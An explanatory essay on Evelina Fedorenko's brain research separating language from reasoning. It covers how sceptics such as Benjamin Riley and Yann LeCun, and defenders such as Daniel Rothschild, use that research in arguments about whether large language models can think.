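# How Evelina Fedorenko's finding that language is separate from thought is used in debates about language models

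## What Fedorenko's research shows and what it says about language models

Evelina Fedorenko is a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how the human brain handles language. For about fifteen years, she and her collaborators have gathered evidence that people use one set of brain areas to produce and understand sentences, and other areas to reason. Her findings are now often cited in debates about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network that is first trained to predict the next piece of text from what came before, and then usually trained further to behave in particular ways.

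Sceptics cite Fedorenko to argue that a machine built on language cannot think, because in people language and thought are separate. Others answer that a network can learn to reason from text, however the brain is organised. A third group follows the brain's organisation by designing systems that keep language and reasoning separate. Fedorenko has also written papers about LLMs, and the qualifications in those papers are relevant to all three uses.

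### Two lines of evidence

In most people, the areas that Fedorenko calls the language network lie along the side of the left frontal and temporal lobes. Together they would be about the size of a strawberry, according to *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language*, a December 2025 interview with her in Quanta Magazine. Their exact position varies, so researchers have to locate them in each participant. The participant reads sentences and then strings of made-up words in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks activity across the brain. Researchers identify the areas that respond more to the sentences as that person's language network. Fedorenko's laboratory has scanned about 1,400 people.

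After locating the language network in a person's brain, researchers can measure its activity while that person does other tasks. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews two decades of such experiments. The network responds to speech, writing and sign language, and it is active both when people understand sentences and when they produce them. It is largely inactive when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or work out what another person believes. Many hard tasks, including mathematics and reading code, instead activate the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain. Reasoning about other people's beliefs and wishes activates a separate theory of mind network.

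Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, found that the language network does respond when people judge the meaning of pictures of events, though less than it responds to sentences about the same events. A brain scan can show that an area is active during a task, but not whether the task needs that area. Two people with extensive damage to the network did the picture task as well as healthy participants.

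Researchers test whether reasoning depends on language by studying people with aphasia, the loss of language ability after brain damage. If it did, people who had lost nearly all their language should reason badly. But researchers have described people with severe aphasia who play chess, compose music, do arithmetic, reason about cause and effect and handle complicated social situations. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that language can also be spared when reasoning is impaired. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, have intellectual disabilities but close to typical language, and some people with brain injuries speak fluently but struggle to solve problems. Neuroscientists call it a dissociation when one ability can work or fail without the other, and take it as evidence that the two rely on different mechanisms. A dissociation in both directions, called a double dissociation,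 is much stronger evidence.

Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) report contrary evidence in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*. People with aphasia did poorly as a group on a standard non-verbal puzzle test, and did worse on items that required reasoning about relations than on those that only required completing a visual pattern. Fedorenko's group replies that the language areas sit close to reasoning areas, so a stroke can damage both. This is a fair reply, since damage to reasoning areas would produce the same pattern. One person who reasons well without language is enough to refute the claim that reasoning requires language, however badly the average patient does, but such a case doesn't show whether language helps other people reason.

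### The 2026 study of logical reasoning

The case for thinking in language looked strongest for logic, because arguments, like sentences, are complex structures built from small parts. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested this case with both methods in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*. Hope Kean is a postdoctoral researcher in Fedorenko's laboratory.

They used three kinds of puzzle. The first tests inductive reasoning, which goes from examples to a rule. A participant sees one list of numbers turn into another, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7], then guesses the rule and tries it on new lists until the answers are right. The second is a matrix puzzle, which takes some induction and some deduction. The participant finds the odd one out among geometric patterns or picks the pattern that completes a set. The third is pure deduction, in which the participant judges whether a conclusion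 follows from two premises. An easy case is "If the block is large, it is blue; the block is large; so it is blue." A harder one is "If the block is large, it is blue; it is not blue; so it is not large." Half of these problems used invented words instead of real ones.

Twenty-nine healthy adults did the puzzles in the scanner, with at least 17 doing each kind. Every puzzle had a hard version and an easy one, and the researchers measured the difference in brain activity between the two. For the number lists, for example, they compared participants discovering a rule with participants applying a rule they had already been given. Both versions involve reading and pressing buttons, so the comparison mostly cancels out that activity, and the remaining difference should reflect the extra reasoning.

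| Task | Comparison | Extra response in the language network (% signal change) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Sentences against made-up words | 1.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Number lists | Finding a rule against applying it | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Matrix puzzles | Hard against easy patterns | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Deduction | Hard against easy arguments | −0.04 | 0.71 |

Rule-finding produced a small but reliable effect in the language network, and the total response was no higher than for reading made-up words. During the deduction problems, the network was about as active as for ordinary sentences, because people had to read the problems, but it was no more active when the logic got harder. Kean and colleagues suggest that the network parses the sentences and that a different system then uses the result to do the inference.

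Reasoning does not seem to have a single brain system of its own, as language does. Rule-finding and matrix puzzles strongly engaged the multiple demand network, but deduction drew on other frontal and parietal areas instead. This partly corrects the 2024 review, which had listed logical reasoning among that network's functions.

The two patients, S.A. (aged 78) and G.S. (aged 50), had large lesions in the left hemisphere. Their grasp of grammar was so poor that they had trouble telling who did what to whom in a sentence about a diver splashing a dolphin. S.A. worked out 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. 39 of 40. Neither score differed significantly from those of 40 healthy people of similar age. G.S. could also sketch some of the rules he had found, such as reversing the order of the numbers. On the matrix test, S.A. scored 25 out of 30 and G.S. scored 26, which are 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations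 above the average for their ages.

Kean and colleagues acknowledge that two patients is a small number. They explain that the study needed people with profound aphasia, who are rare, because anyone with milder damage might reason using whatever language remains. The patients' matrix scores are well above average and leave little doubt. The comparison on number rules is weaker, because a statistical test on a single person detects only a large deficit. The patients also could not attempt the purely deductive problems, which are posed in words, so the evidence that deduction doesn't require language comes mainly from the scans. Kean and colleagues add that functional MRI might miss a brief use of language, and that their results concern adults, which leaves open whether a child needs language to learn to reason.

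One of the open questions at the end of the paper bears on LLMs. It is whether language and logic separate because the two tasks inevitably demand different computations, or because of an accident of biological evolution. The paper proposes using neural network models to find out. Anyone who infers limits on LLMs from the separation in the brain is assuming the first answer. In MIT's news report on the study, *Separating logic and language* (Michalowski, 2026), Kean says only that comparing LLMs with the brain might offer useful ideas for future models.

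### Formal and functional competence

The fullest statement on LLMs that Fedorenko has co-authored is an older paper, *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023). It was first posted in January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and a revised version was published in 2024. Kyle Mahowald, a linguist, and Anna Ivanova, a cognitive scientist, co-led the work, and Fedorenko is the last of the six authors.

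They divide language ability into two parts. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, including what words mean and how they combine. It covers general rules, such as the one that requires "are" in "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep", and oddities, such as English allowing "a beautiful five days in New York" but not "a days". Functional linguistic competence is everything else a speaker needs to use language in the world: reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a changing situation, and working out what other people mean. They base this division on the brain, where the language network handles formal competence and functional competence depends on other networks.

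"Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models" uses this distinction to identify two fallacies, both of which treat language and thought as one ability. The first is "good at language -> good at thought". When people hear fluent speech, they assume the speaker can think, which is safe to assume about other people but not about machines. The second is "bad at thought -> bad at language". Critics pointed to the blunders LLMs made about the physical world and concluded that nothing about language could be learned from studying them. The paper quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 2019 compared deep learning to a bulldozer, useful for engineering but uninformative about human language. People who cite the paper against LLMs tend to remember the first fallacy, but a good part of the paper defends LLMs against the second.

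They judged LLMs' formal competence favourably. One model trained on roughly as many words as a child hears scored 86% on a test of telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, compared with 89% for people. LLMs had also learned very rare constructions, including one that appeared only 58 times in 7 billion sentences.

Models did worse on functional competence. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) could add two-digit numbers but not reliably three-digit ones, and GPT-4 failed at arithmetic with large numbers. Models could write incoherent text such as "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." They passed some tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs but scored below chance when experimenters added simple controls. A model could also use the pattern "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly but, when told that the syntax was better, fail to infer that the semantics was better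 too.

These results are about systems that are now several generations old, so they are only of historical interest as a description of what LLMs can do. In the 2023 version of the paper, the authors wrote that LLMs "still fail at functional competence tasks". In the 2024 version, they were already calling the models' functional competence uneven and observed that it often depended on specialised further training.

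The paper's qualifications have held up better. In the first version, the authors say that by LLMs they chiefly mean "pure" language models, such as the original GPT-3, which learn only by predicting words. They describe ChatGPT, which had also learned from human ratings of its answers, as more than just an LLM. Their use of the term is narrower than the usual one today, and most of the paper's criticism applies to the pure models. They also say they are not suggesting that approaches that start from an LLM must run into hard limits.

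The 2024 version states more explicitly that the authors are not claiming functional competence is "out of reach" for models based on language. They write that language input can strengthen many non-linguistic abilities. For example, they note that babies learn new categories more easily when the categories have names, and that children who gain access to language late are also late in learning to reason about other minds. Since text also contains vast amounts of information about the world, they conclude that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much of functional competence.

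They recommend modularity, meaning separate mechanisms for the two kinds of competence, which designers might build in or which might form on their own during training. In one place they suggest that successful models "will need to be" modular, but elsewhere they call the idea a speculation. When they ask whether a system without the brain's modular structure could be competent in both ways, they answer "In theory, yes", because different architectures can produce similar behaviour. They call building the separation into the architecture "perhaps the most fail-safe path" to humanlike use of language. This is cautious engineering advice, and it would be hard to derive a proof of impossibility from it.

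### Communication and understanding

The 2024 *Nature* article by Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, the one sceptics most often have in mind, is almost entirely about people. It mentions LLMs only in passing, mainly as tools for studying how the brain processes language. Besides presenting the evidence from scans and aphasia, the article argues that languages have the features expected of an efficient code for communication. Common words tend to be short. Word order tends to keep related words close together, which makes sentences easier to produce and follow. Ambiguity also makes communication more efficient, because speakers can reuse short words and leave out what the listener already knows, but it would have no use in a medium for private thought.

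Fedorenko and colleagues conclude from this that language serves mainly to communicate, and that it "reflects, rather than gives rise to," the sophistication of human thinking. They still credit language with carrying knowledge from one generation to the next, and they doubt that our species would have succeeded without it. The claim that language reflects thought is compatible with more than one conclusion about machines. If language is a product of thought, a large body of text contains many traces of thinking, but the article does not discuss how much a learner could recover from them.

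When the *Nature* article came out, Mahowald, who had no part in it, told The New York Times (2024) that the separation of language from thought could help explain why systems like ChatGPT were so good at some tasks and so bad at others.

Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *What does it mean to understand language?* that the language network understands language only shallowly. It works out how the words in a sentence fit together and forms a rough representation of the meaning, based on how people use words. It responds as strongly to Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog, and it handles only short stretches of language. Deep understanding means building a mental model of what the words describe. Casto and colleagues propose that this requires sending information from the language network to brain areas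 that deal with minds, objects and places.

The paper presents this as a hypothesis. The best evidence concerns the theory of mind network, which becomes active when people merely read a story about what a character believes. For most other destinations the evidence is suggestive or missing, and researchers have not agreed on a test of how deeply a person has understood a sentence.

Casto and colleagues name early LLMs such as GPT-2, from 2019, as the clearest examples of systems with only shallow understanding. They consider LLMs with added components, such as vision models or logic provers, the closest parallel to the brain. But they also cite work in which LLMs without such components, trained only on text, developed brain-like specialisation for language and for other kinds of cognition. They list as an open question whether artificial systems need extra modules for deep understanding.

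### Fedorenko's own remarks on LLMs

In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Fedorenko describes the language network as "a glorified parser" and "a pretty shallow system". When the interviewer asks whether she is saying that there is essentially an LLM inside everyone's brain, she replies "Pretty much" and explains that the network has a lot in common with early LLMs, which learned the patterns of a language and the relations between its words. The interviewer, not Fedorenko, uses the word "mindless". Fedorenko makes the comparison with early models to explain a part of the brain. Anyone who uses it to judge current LLMs would also have to show that later training has added nothing important.

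She does not seem to believe that herself. In MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, from November 2025, she says that until recently she was among those who expected neural networks that can reason to be "a long ways off". Developers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train reasoning models, which are LLMs that work through a problem in steps. She says these models seem to do much better at many thinking tasks, including mathematics and programming.

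Her laboratory compared such models with people on seven types of problem. The researchers timed the people and counted the tokens, or pieces of text, that the models produced while working out an answer. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. The ranking of problem types matched too, with arithmetic taking the least time and fewest tokens and a set of abstract puzzles with coloured grids taking the most. Fedorenko calls the convergence striking, given that nobody designed the models to resemble people. The models may still solve the problems differently from people, and the researchers say they do not yet know whether the models represent information as the brain does.

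In Nautilus' *Do We Think in Pictures, Words, or… Code?* (2026), Fedorenko said that, in her view, the field's best guess is that much of human thought resembles pieces of computer code. This idea is known as the probabilistic language of thought, but the "language" has nothing to do with English or Russian. Many people hear an inner voice, but she argues that it cannot be essential to complex thinking because a fair number of people report none.

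Andrea Gregor de Varda, who ran the comparison with reasoning models, suspects that they, like people, don't reason in language. The steps they write out often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and he takes this as a sign that the real computation happens in an abstract form. If he is right, an LLM can learn from text, and write text while it works, without thinking in words. He and Fedorenko still want to know whether the models can solve problems that depend on knowledge of the world that their training texts never state.

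## The argument that language models cannot think because language is not thought

Benjamin Riley, the founder of a venture called Cognitive Resonance, turned Fedorenko's research against the AI industry in "Large language mistake", an essay that The Verge published in November 2025. The heads of several AI companies had been saying that superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any person, was close. Riley replied that they were betting on language, and that language is not intelligence. His argument can be set out like this:

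1. Human thought is largely independent of human language.
2. LLMs are models of language. They find correlations between pieces of text and use them to predict what comes next.
3. So there is little reason to believe that scaling them up, with more data and more computing power, will produce intelligence that equals or surpasses ours.

For the claim about human thought, Riley relies on the 2024 *Nature* article and adds that babies plainly think before they can talk. The evidence is good, at least for adults, although the philosopher Guy Dove told The New York Times that he thought Fedorenko and her colleagues were going too far. But Riley's conclusion does not follow without a further premise, that a system trained on language can acquire only what language itself contributes to human thinking.

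Riley partly recognizes the problem. He considers the objection that chess programs beat people by methods unlike ours, so an LLM might also become superintelligent in its own way. He answers "Maybe!" but sees no obvious reason to expect it from training on text, because people know many things, such as how to ride a bike, that are hard to put into words. If a machine might reach intelligence by a different route, the layout of the human brain is no longer evidence against it, and Riley's case rests on what text leaves out.

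The essay ends with a separate claim, that even an AI system with the full range of human abilities would not make great scientific leaps. Riley draws on the historian Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Richard Rorty to argue that such leaps come from people who are dissatisfied with existing ideas. He says an AI system has no reason to be dissatisfied with its data, so it can only remix what people already know. Fedorenko's work provides no evidence for or against this claim. *The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply to Riley on Substack, objects that Einstein also worked from existing material, including Maxwell's electromagnetic theory and Ernst Mach's ideas about frames of reference. It adds that the useful kind of dissatisfaction is noticing where a theory fails. A machine could do that without feelings, and the mathematical proofs that AI systems found in 2026 already go well beyond the "common-sense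 repository" that Riley predicted.

### From brain areas to machines

Fedorenko's finding describes how the human brain divides up its work, whereas what a neural network can compute depends on its architecture, size and training. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) accordingly separates the question of how useful language is for training AI from the question of what role it plays in human cognition. Fedorenko's experiments address only the second question.

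Some features of the human brain matter little for intelligence. Most people process language mainly in the left hemisphere, but some do it in the right with no apparent disadvantage. Surgeons sometimes remove a whole hemisphere from a young child to treat epilepsy, and the child can still develop close-to-normal abilities. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) use these examples to ask whether the separation of language from reasoning is also incidental or is necessary for intelligence.

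Hope Kean led the 2026 study of logical reasoning. In Dolan (2026), *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language*, she says that the separation she found in people need not be the only architecture that can support complex thought, and that artificial systems may reach similar abilities with "very different internal representations and computations".

Someone could still defend Riley by arguing that the separation is necessary, and that an LLM lacks it because it models only what the language network does. "LLMs model language" would then mean that they contain only a language system, not just that they learn from text. Mahowald and colleagues had already found similarities between LLMs and the language network in 2023, but they did not claim a one-to-one correspondence, since LLMs also learn patterns unrelated to human linguistic ability, such as where a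 line of text breaks.

Han and colleagues tested the idea directly by giving six LLMs, with between 24 and 123 billion parameters, 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Every problem came in two versions that differed in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers compared each model's activity on the two versions to calculate how strongly each neuron's change affected the answer. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the strongest effect on the answers. These sets overlapped by an average of 12.9% for tasks in the same area and 3.0% for tasks in different areas.

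To test whether the models relied on these neurons, the researchers replaced the neurons' activity with activity from the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same area and 2.5% on tasks in different areas. The separation was clearest for language, where interfering with the neurons for one task cut accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% and on reasoning tasks by less than 0.5%. The models began to make grammatical mistakes but largely kept their ability to reason, much as people with aphasia do.

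Riley writes that if you take language away from an LLM, "you are left with literally nothing at all". This is true in the sense that the network would have had nothing to learn from without text, but a trained LLM does have abilities apart from its handling of language.

The study has limits. All six models had received further training to follow instructions, so they were not pure word predictors, though Han and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that such training leaves the underlying circuits mostly intact. They assigned tasks to areas based on what is known about the brain, but nobody has scanned people doing many of these tasks. The problems were short, and the researchers kept only items that the models could solve, so the results concern how LLMs organise their reasoning and do not establish how far it extends.

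They also repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 showed a broad division between language and everything else, but no separation among the three kinds of reasoning. So Fedorenko may well be right to compare the language network with early LLMs, but the comparison may not hold for larger ones.

So Riley's inference has difficulties whether or not intelligence requires separate systems for language and reasoning. If it doesn't, an LLM could be intelligent without them, and if it does, training on text appears to produce them.

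### Traces of reasoning in text

Another way to rescue the argument is to say that text contains only the surface of thought, so a learner could never recover the reasoning that produced it. Fedorenko and her co-authors wrote that language "reflects" the sophistication of human thought, and *The Larger Language Mistake* replies that a reflection has to correspond to the thing reflected. Languages have the shape they do because speakers have thoughts to convey. Two systems can be separate in the brain while the output of one carries a great deal of information about the other. The reply distinguishes neural from informational separability and says that Fedorenko's evidence establishes only the neural kind.

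*Is Language Finished?*, a Substack essay about the Kean study, takes the opposite view further than Riley or Fedorenko and her colleagues do. It concludes that AI "has no access" to logic through symbols, mathematics or language, and that people cannot pass reasoning on to one another in words. The second claim is wrong, since people learn to do proofs from textbooks.

The same essay quotes a passage more helpful to the sceptics, from the preprint of the Kean study. In it, Kean and her co-authors write that natural language is too vague and ambiguous to be a reliable medium for formal inference, and that LLMs did better on reasoning tasks when researchers translated the problems into formal logic and gave them to a separate solver. This is a reason to avoid reasoning in sentences, but it doesn't show that a network trained on sentences has to reason in them.

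In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most or all of the content words in passages with random nonsense and asked LLMs to translate the result. From "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", a model recovered "He dragged a spare chair". The remaining structure was enough to narrow down the meaning, though recovering a meaning falls short of reasoning about it. The result is surprising if one thinks of text as form without content.

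*The Larger Language Mistake* gives a similar demonstration. Anthropic's Claude read a parody paper made up almost entirely of the word "chicken" and inferred that the original subject was probably image or video compression. The test is unreliable because the parody is famous and Claude's training data may have included descriptions of it.

The reply also claims too much. It says that Riley's position "simply cannot be true", and that a system able to process language can therefore perform inference on the structure that language encodes. But text may contain traces of reasoning that a particular learner fails to pick up. The reply refutes Riley's deduction, but it does not show that LLMs reason, which would require evidence about the models themselves.

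Riley answered his critics in a newsletter post, which *The Larger Language Mistake* quotes. He responds to the claim that written language encodes thought by citing the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, the things people can do but cannot easily explain, such as playing an instrument. He also argues that human cognition is the best available baseline because intelligence is a fuzzy concept, and that it would be odd to set the brain aside when it inspired artificial neural networks. The appeal to a human baseline is hard to reconcile with his own chess example.

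The argument from tacit knowledge is better. It is about gaps in the training data, so it would be just as strong if language and reasoning used all the same neurons. How much these gaps limit an LLM depends on how much of the missing knowledge the model can infer from descriptions, and on whether developers also train it on images, video or action. In the same post, Riley restates his thesis as "scaling up linguistic data will not be sufficient to deliver omniscient robots", which many people who expect a great deal from AI could accept.

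### How the argument spread

Riley wrote only that there was little reason to expect general intelligence from LLMs, but Slashdot and Futurism put the claim more strongly. Slashdot gave the essay a blunter title, *'AI Can't Think'*, and Futurism reported that, according to an expert, LLMs are "fundamentally incapable of being intelligent".

Within days, a federal judge in Michigan cited the essay. The Volokh Conspiracy's *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions* (2025) reproduces long extracts from the ruling, Jarrus v. Governor, which Judge F. Kay Behm issued on December 2, 2025. Michael Jarrus and his mother, who had no lawyer, had used ChatGPT to write objections to a magistrate judge's warning about AI. The cases they cited were real, but the filing overstated what the courts had decided. Behm fined them $300 each for three misrepresented citations.

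Judge Behm reasoned that a person who overstates a precedent might be able to explain how it could extend to a new situation, whereas an LLM "does not reason in the way a litigant must". To support this, Behm quoted Riley's statement that LLMs "emulate the communicative function of language" and do not perform the separate process of thinking. The Verge's *Large language mistake, legal edition* congratulated Riley on the citation.

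The fines did not depend on neuroscience, because Rule 11 of the federal court rules makes people who sign a filing responsible for its legal claims. The Jarruses had not checked theirs despite a warning, and they would have broken the rule even if a brilliant but careless human had drafted the text. Michigan judges were also suspicious of chatbots without Riley's influence. Behm had already sanctioned lawyers over AI use in July 2025, in *Consolidated Opinion and Order Imposing Sanctions for Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That August, Mealey's *Chatbots Are 'Word Guessers,' Judge Says In Sanctioning Attorneys $1,485* (2025) reported that a federal judge in Flint had called chatbots "word guessers".

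According to *The Larger Language Mistake*, Riley also reported praise from the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik. Gopnik doubts that LLMs are intelligent agents for her own reasons. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), she calls them "cultural technologies", like writing, print and libraries, which give people access to information that others have created. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, develops the idea from the history of such technologies. Her view concerns what kind of thing an LLM is, and it assumes that text holds a great deal of human knowledge.

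The Kean study prompted further debate in July 2026. Huxiu's *MIT重磅发现* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means "Major discovery at MIT", says that LeCun shared the study on social media and that the study confirms his view of LLMs. The commentary asks whether an AI trained only on language should be expected to learn to reason if human reasoning bypasses the language areas. It compares this to learning the piano by reading sheet music, and says that MIT's brain scientists have answered no.

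They have not, as Kean's remarks about artificial systems make clear. The commentary even describes Han and colleagues' findings, including that the models could still reason about physics after the researchers disabled their language neurons. It presents this as a sign of deep principles that brains and machines share, but does not seem to take into account that the models developed their reasoning neurons through the training it calls a dead end.

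### LeCun's case against LLMs

LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, and now chairs AMI Labs, a company building an alternative to LLMs. He has argued since the start of the ChatGPT era that scaling LLMs won't lead to general intelligence (Semafor, *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang*, 2026), so he did not get the idea from Riley.

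LeCun gives his reasons in an interview, LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, without mentioning Fedorenko. One reason is that a model can assign a probability to every possible next word, because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video. He concludes that a system has to learn an abstract description of the world that leaves out the unpredictable details, and make its predictions within that description.

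Another reason he gives is that a pure LLM does not plan by searching for actions that lead to its goal. He says an intelligent system should do this using a world model, which predicts what would happen if it took a given action. Some newer systems generate many candidate answers and pick the best, which he regards as a very primitive version of this search. He also thinks developers can't train an LLM for every question it might be asked, so it will sometimes fail on something basic.

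These arguments are about statistics, search and the cost of training, and they would be just as strong if brain scans had shown people reasoning with their language areas. LeCun comes closest to Fedorenko's work when he says that search should take place in an abstract space and not "in token space or language", because that is how humans operate. Her findings support his claim about humans. It is less clear whether LLMs differ from humans in this respect, since they too compute with abstract internal representations before they produce any words.

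LeCun's stronger statements need separate evidence. In April 2026 he said that AI systems that manipulate language are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). The models that Han and colleagues studied averaged 81% on written problems about topics such as buoyancy and stability. Written problems are much easier than acting in the world, but a system with no grasp of physical objects should not do so well on them.

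### Marcus and the second blue ball

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, makes a different argument from Riley's. The paper by Mahowald and colleagues had concluded that LLMs were good at language and bad at thought. In The Atlantic in early 2023, Marcus disputed that the models were good even at language, and gave the phrase "the second blue ball" as an example of their failures. Anna Ivanova, who co-led the paper, answered that this was a test of using language, which in the paper's terms would make it a failure of functional competence.

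The example falls near the border between language and thought. To understand the phrase, a reader has to apply "second" to the blue balls only, and not look for a ball that is both blue and second in line. Mahowald and colleagues count the way word meanings combine as formal competence, which supports Marcus. But finding the right ball in a real row also takes counting and keeping track of objects, which supports Ivanova. Either way, Marcus was rejecting the paper's favourable verdict on the models' language, and with it the neat contrast between fluent language and poor thought on which Riley relies.

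Marcus is also an awkward ally for anyone who argues from brain evidence. The preprint of the Kean study cites a 2001 work of his among those that stressed the similarity between the structures of language and abstract reasoning. The citation is background to a hypothesis that the study's brain scans count against.

### Timelines and risk

Riley and LeCun both use their arguments to dispute forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, will arrive. At Brown, LeCun called the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but said within five years we might at best be convinced we are on a good path.

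Fedorenko's research is of little help in predicting when AGI will arrive. It contains no measure of how much data or computing power a machine would need to reason, and her own guess about when reasoning models would arrive proved too cautious. Forecasts also have to cover the systems that companies actually make, which now include much besides word prediction, so even a proof that pure LLMs could never become generally intelligent would not settle the date.

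One use of the argument in discussions of risk is to play down superintelligence. Riley calls superintelligence "speculative science fiction", and LeCun dismissed as absurd his fellow Turing Award winners' warnings that AI might threaten humanity. The brain research gives this use very little support, because it doesn't show that text-trained systems must stay below human ability. A system also doesn't have to think as people do to cause harm. LeCun made this point himself at Brown, when he said that AI agents that act without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous".

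The argument is also used to warn people against trusting fluent text, and the research supports this use. The warning requires only that good language and good reasoning can occur separately, as they do in some people with brain injuries, whereas the forecast about AGI requires that good language can never lead to good reasoning in a machine. Mahowald told The New York Times that fluent, grammatical text "may or may not have coherent underlying thought". Anyone who takes this seriously will check a chatbot's legal citations, as the Jarruses should have done, whether or not the chatbot can reason.

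## The argument that training on language can still produce reasoning

Someone can accept everything Fedorenko has found about the brain and still expect a machine to learn to reason from text. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) goes further in *Language and Thought*, arguing that the success of LLMs shows how useful language is for thinking. He drafted the chapter in summer 2024 and lightly edited it in May 2026, adding that the reasoning models released in the meantime support his conclusions.

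### Rothschild's argument from the success of LLMs

Rothschild treats the AI industry as an enormous, unplanned experiment in cognitive science. Companies have trained neural networks on text, images, video and games, and in his view only those trained extensively on language became good at domain-general reasoning. By this he means drawing sensible conclusions about many subjects, such as physical objects, numbers and other people's goals, and combining them. Networks trained without language learned to recognise faces or play Go, but each could do only a narrow range of tasks.

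Rothschild uses "reasoning" in an undemanding sense, in which a system reasons if it produces reasonable inferences, whatever goes on inside it. A fluent system can still fail to meet this standard. He imagines a chatbot that, when asked why American states have different birds as mascots, replies "Birds build nests in many states." It would have mastered English but be useless at reasoning. He therefore accepts the distinction that Mahowald and colleagues draw between formal and functional competence, and says that LLMs turned out to have a good deal of both.

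His explanation is that language is compressed. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits of computer storage, while a 15-second video of the theft takes up about 12 million, most of which encode details that don't matter. Predicting what comes next is far easier when people have already left those details out. A network trained on video has to learn which features of a scene are important, but the text used to train an LLM already contains many of these abstractions.

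Rothschild takes the contrast between text and video partly from LeCun, who uses it to argue against LLMs. LeCun concludes that an intelligent system has to learn its own abstract description of the world, while Rothschild concludes that language already provides one. Both could be right if language describes the world well but leaves a lot out.

Rothschild disagrees with Fedorenko and her co-authors about whether language merely reflects human thinking, but he doesn't claim that people need language to reason. He thinks language makes some kinds of inference much easier, and he calls this compatible with their claim that "language is not necessary for any tested form of thought". He does not discuss aphasia, but his view can accommodate it, since the patients used language for decades before losing it, and it may have helped to form the abilities they kept. The brain scans in the study by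 Kean and colleagues are harder to reconcile with his view. If adults found deduction easier in language, one might expect their language network to become more active as the logic got harder, but it did not.

Rothschild's inference from machines is open to doubt in other ways. Text is both a compact format and a vast record of what people know and have worked out, and the success of LLMs doesn't show which property was responsible. Rothschild partly concedes this when he says that LLMs benefit from large amounts of information in language, and not from language alone. He also acknowledges that GPT-4 probably owed some of its ability to components that OpenAI had not made public.

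He calls language a "medium of thought", but a network can learn from sentences without doing its computation in sentences. Henry Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, collects evidence that the words a model writes as it reasons can be separated from its computation. Reasoning that switches between languages can still help a model, meaningless filler can replace the written steps on some tasks, and researchers have built models that reason without writing any words.

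The claim that only language-trained systems have general reasoning abilities may also become outdated. Rothschild says a network with no language training would refute him if it could continue videos in a way that showed a grasp of causes and goals, or learn new video games as fast as people do. LeCun hopes to build something close to this.

These doubts don't help Riley much, because answering him requires only the positive half of Rothschild's claim, that networks trained on text can reason across many subjects.

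### Sripada's "cognitive cousin"

Rothschild suspects that whatever LLMs are doing is "profoundly different" from human thought. Chandra Sripada, a professor of philosophy and psychiatry at the University of Michigan, thinks the resemblance is close. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll on the Mindscape podcast, he contrasts the idea of an LLM as an alien intelligence that has found its own way to sound human with the idea of it as a "cognitive cousin" that has arrived at many of the same methods as people. He favours the second view because he believes prediction is such a powerful way to learn that it leads brains and networks to similar principles.

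His evidence consists of quirks that psychologists documented in people decades ago:

- Readers stumble over "The horse raced past the barn fell", because they take "raced" as the main verb until the last word. LLMs stumble there too.
- People who memorise a list recall its beginning and end better than its middle, and one word tends to bring its neighbours to mind. Sripada says LLMs show the same pattern with words in a prompt.
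- A green L stands out at once among red Ls but takes longer to find among red Ls and green Ts. Models that process images as well as text also have more trouble with the second search.

Carroll objects that LLMs have made mistakes no person would make, such as miscounting the Rs in "strawberry". Sripada replies that an LLM receives text in chunks, usually larger than a letter, so this is more like a limit of eyesight than of thinking. He also wants researchers to look at the mechanisms rather than settle the matter by counting similarities and differences in behaviour. One of his examples is an Anthropic experiment in which a model completing a rhyme had selected the last word, "rabbit", before it wrote the words leading up to it.

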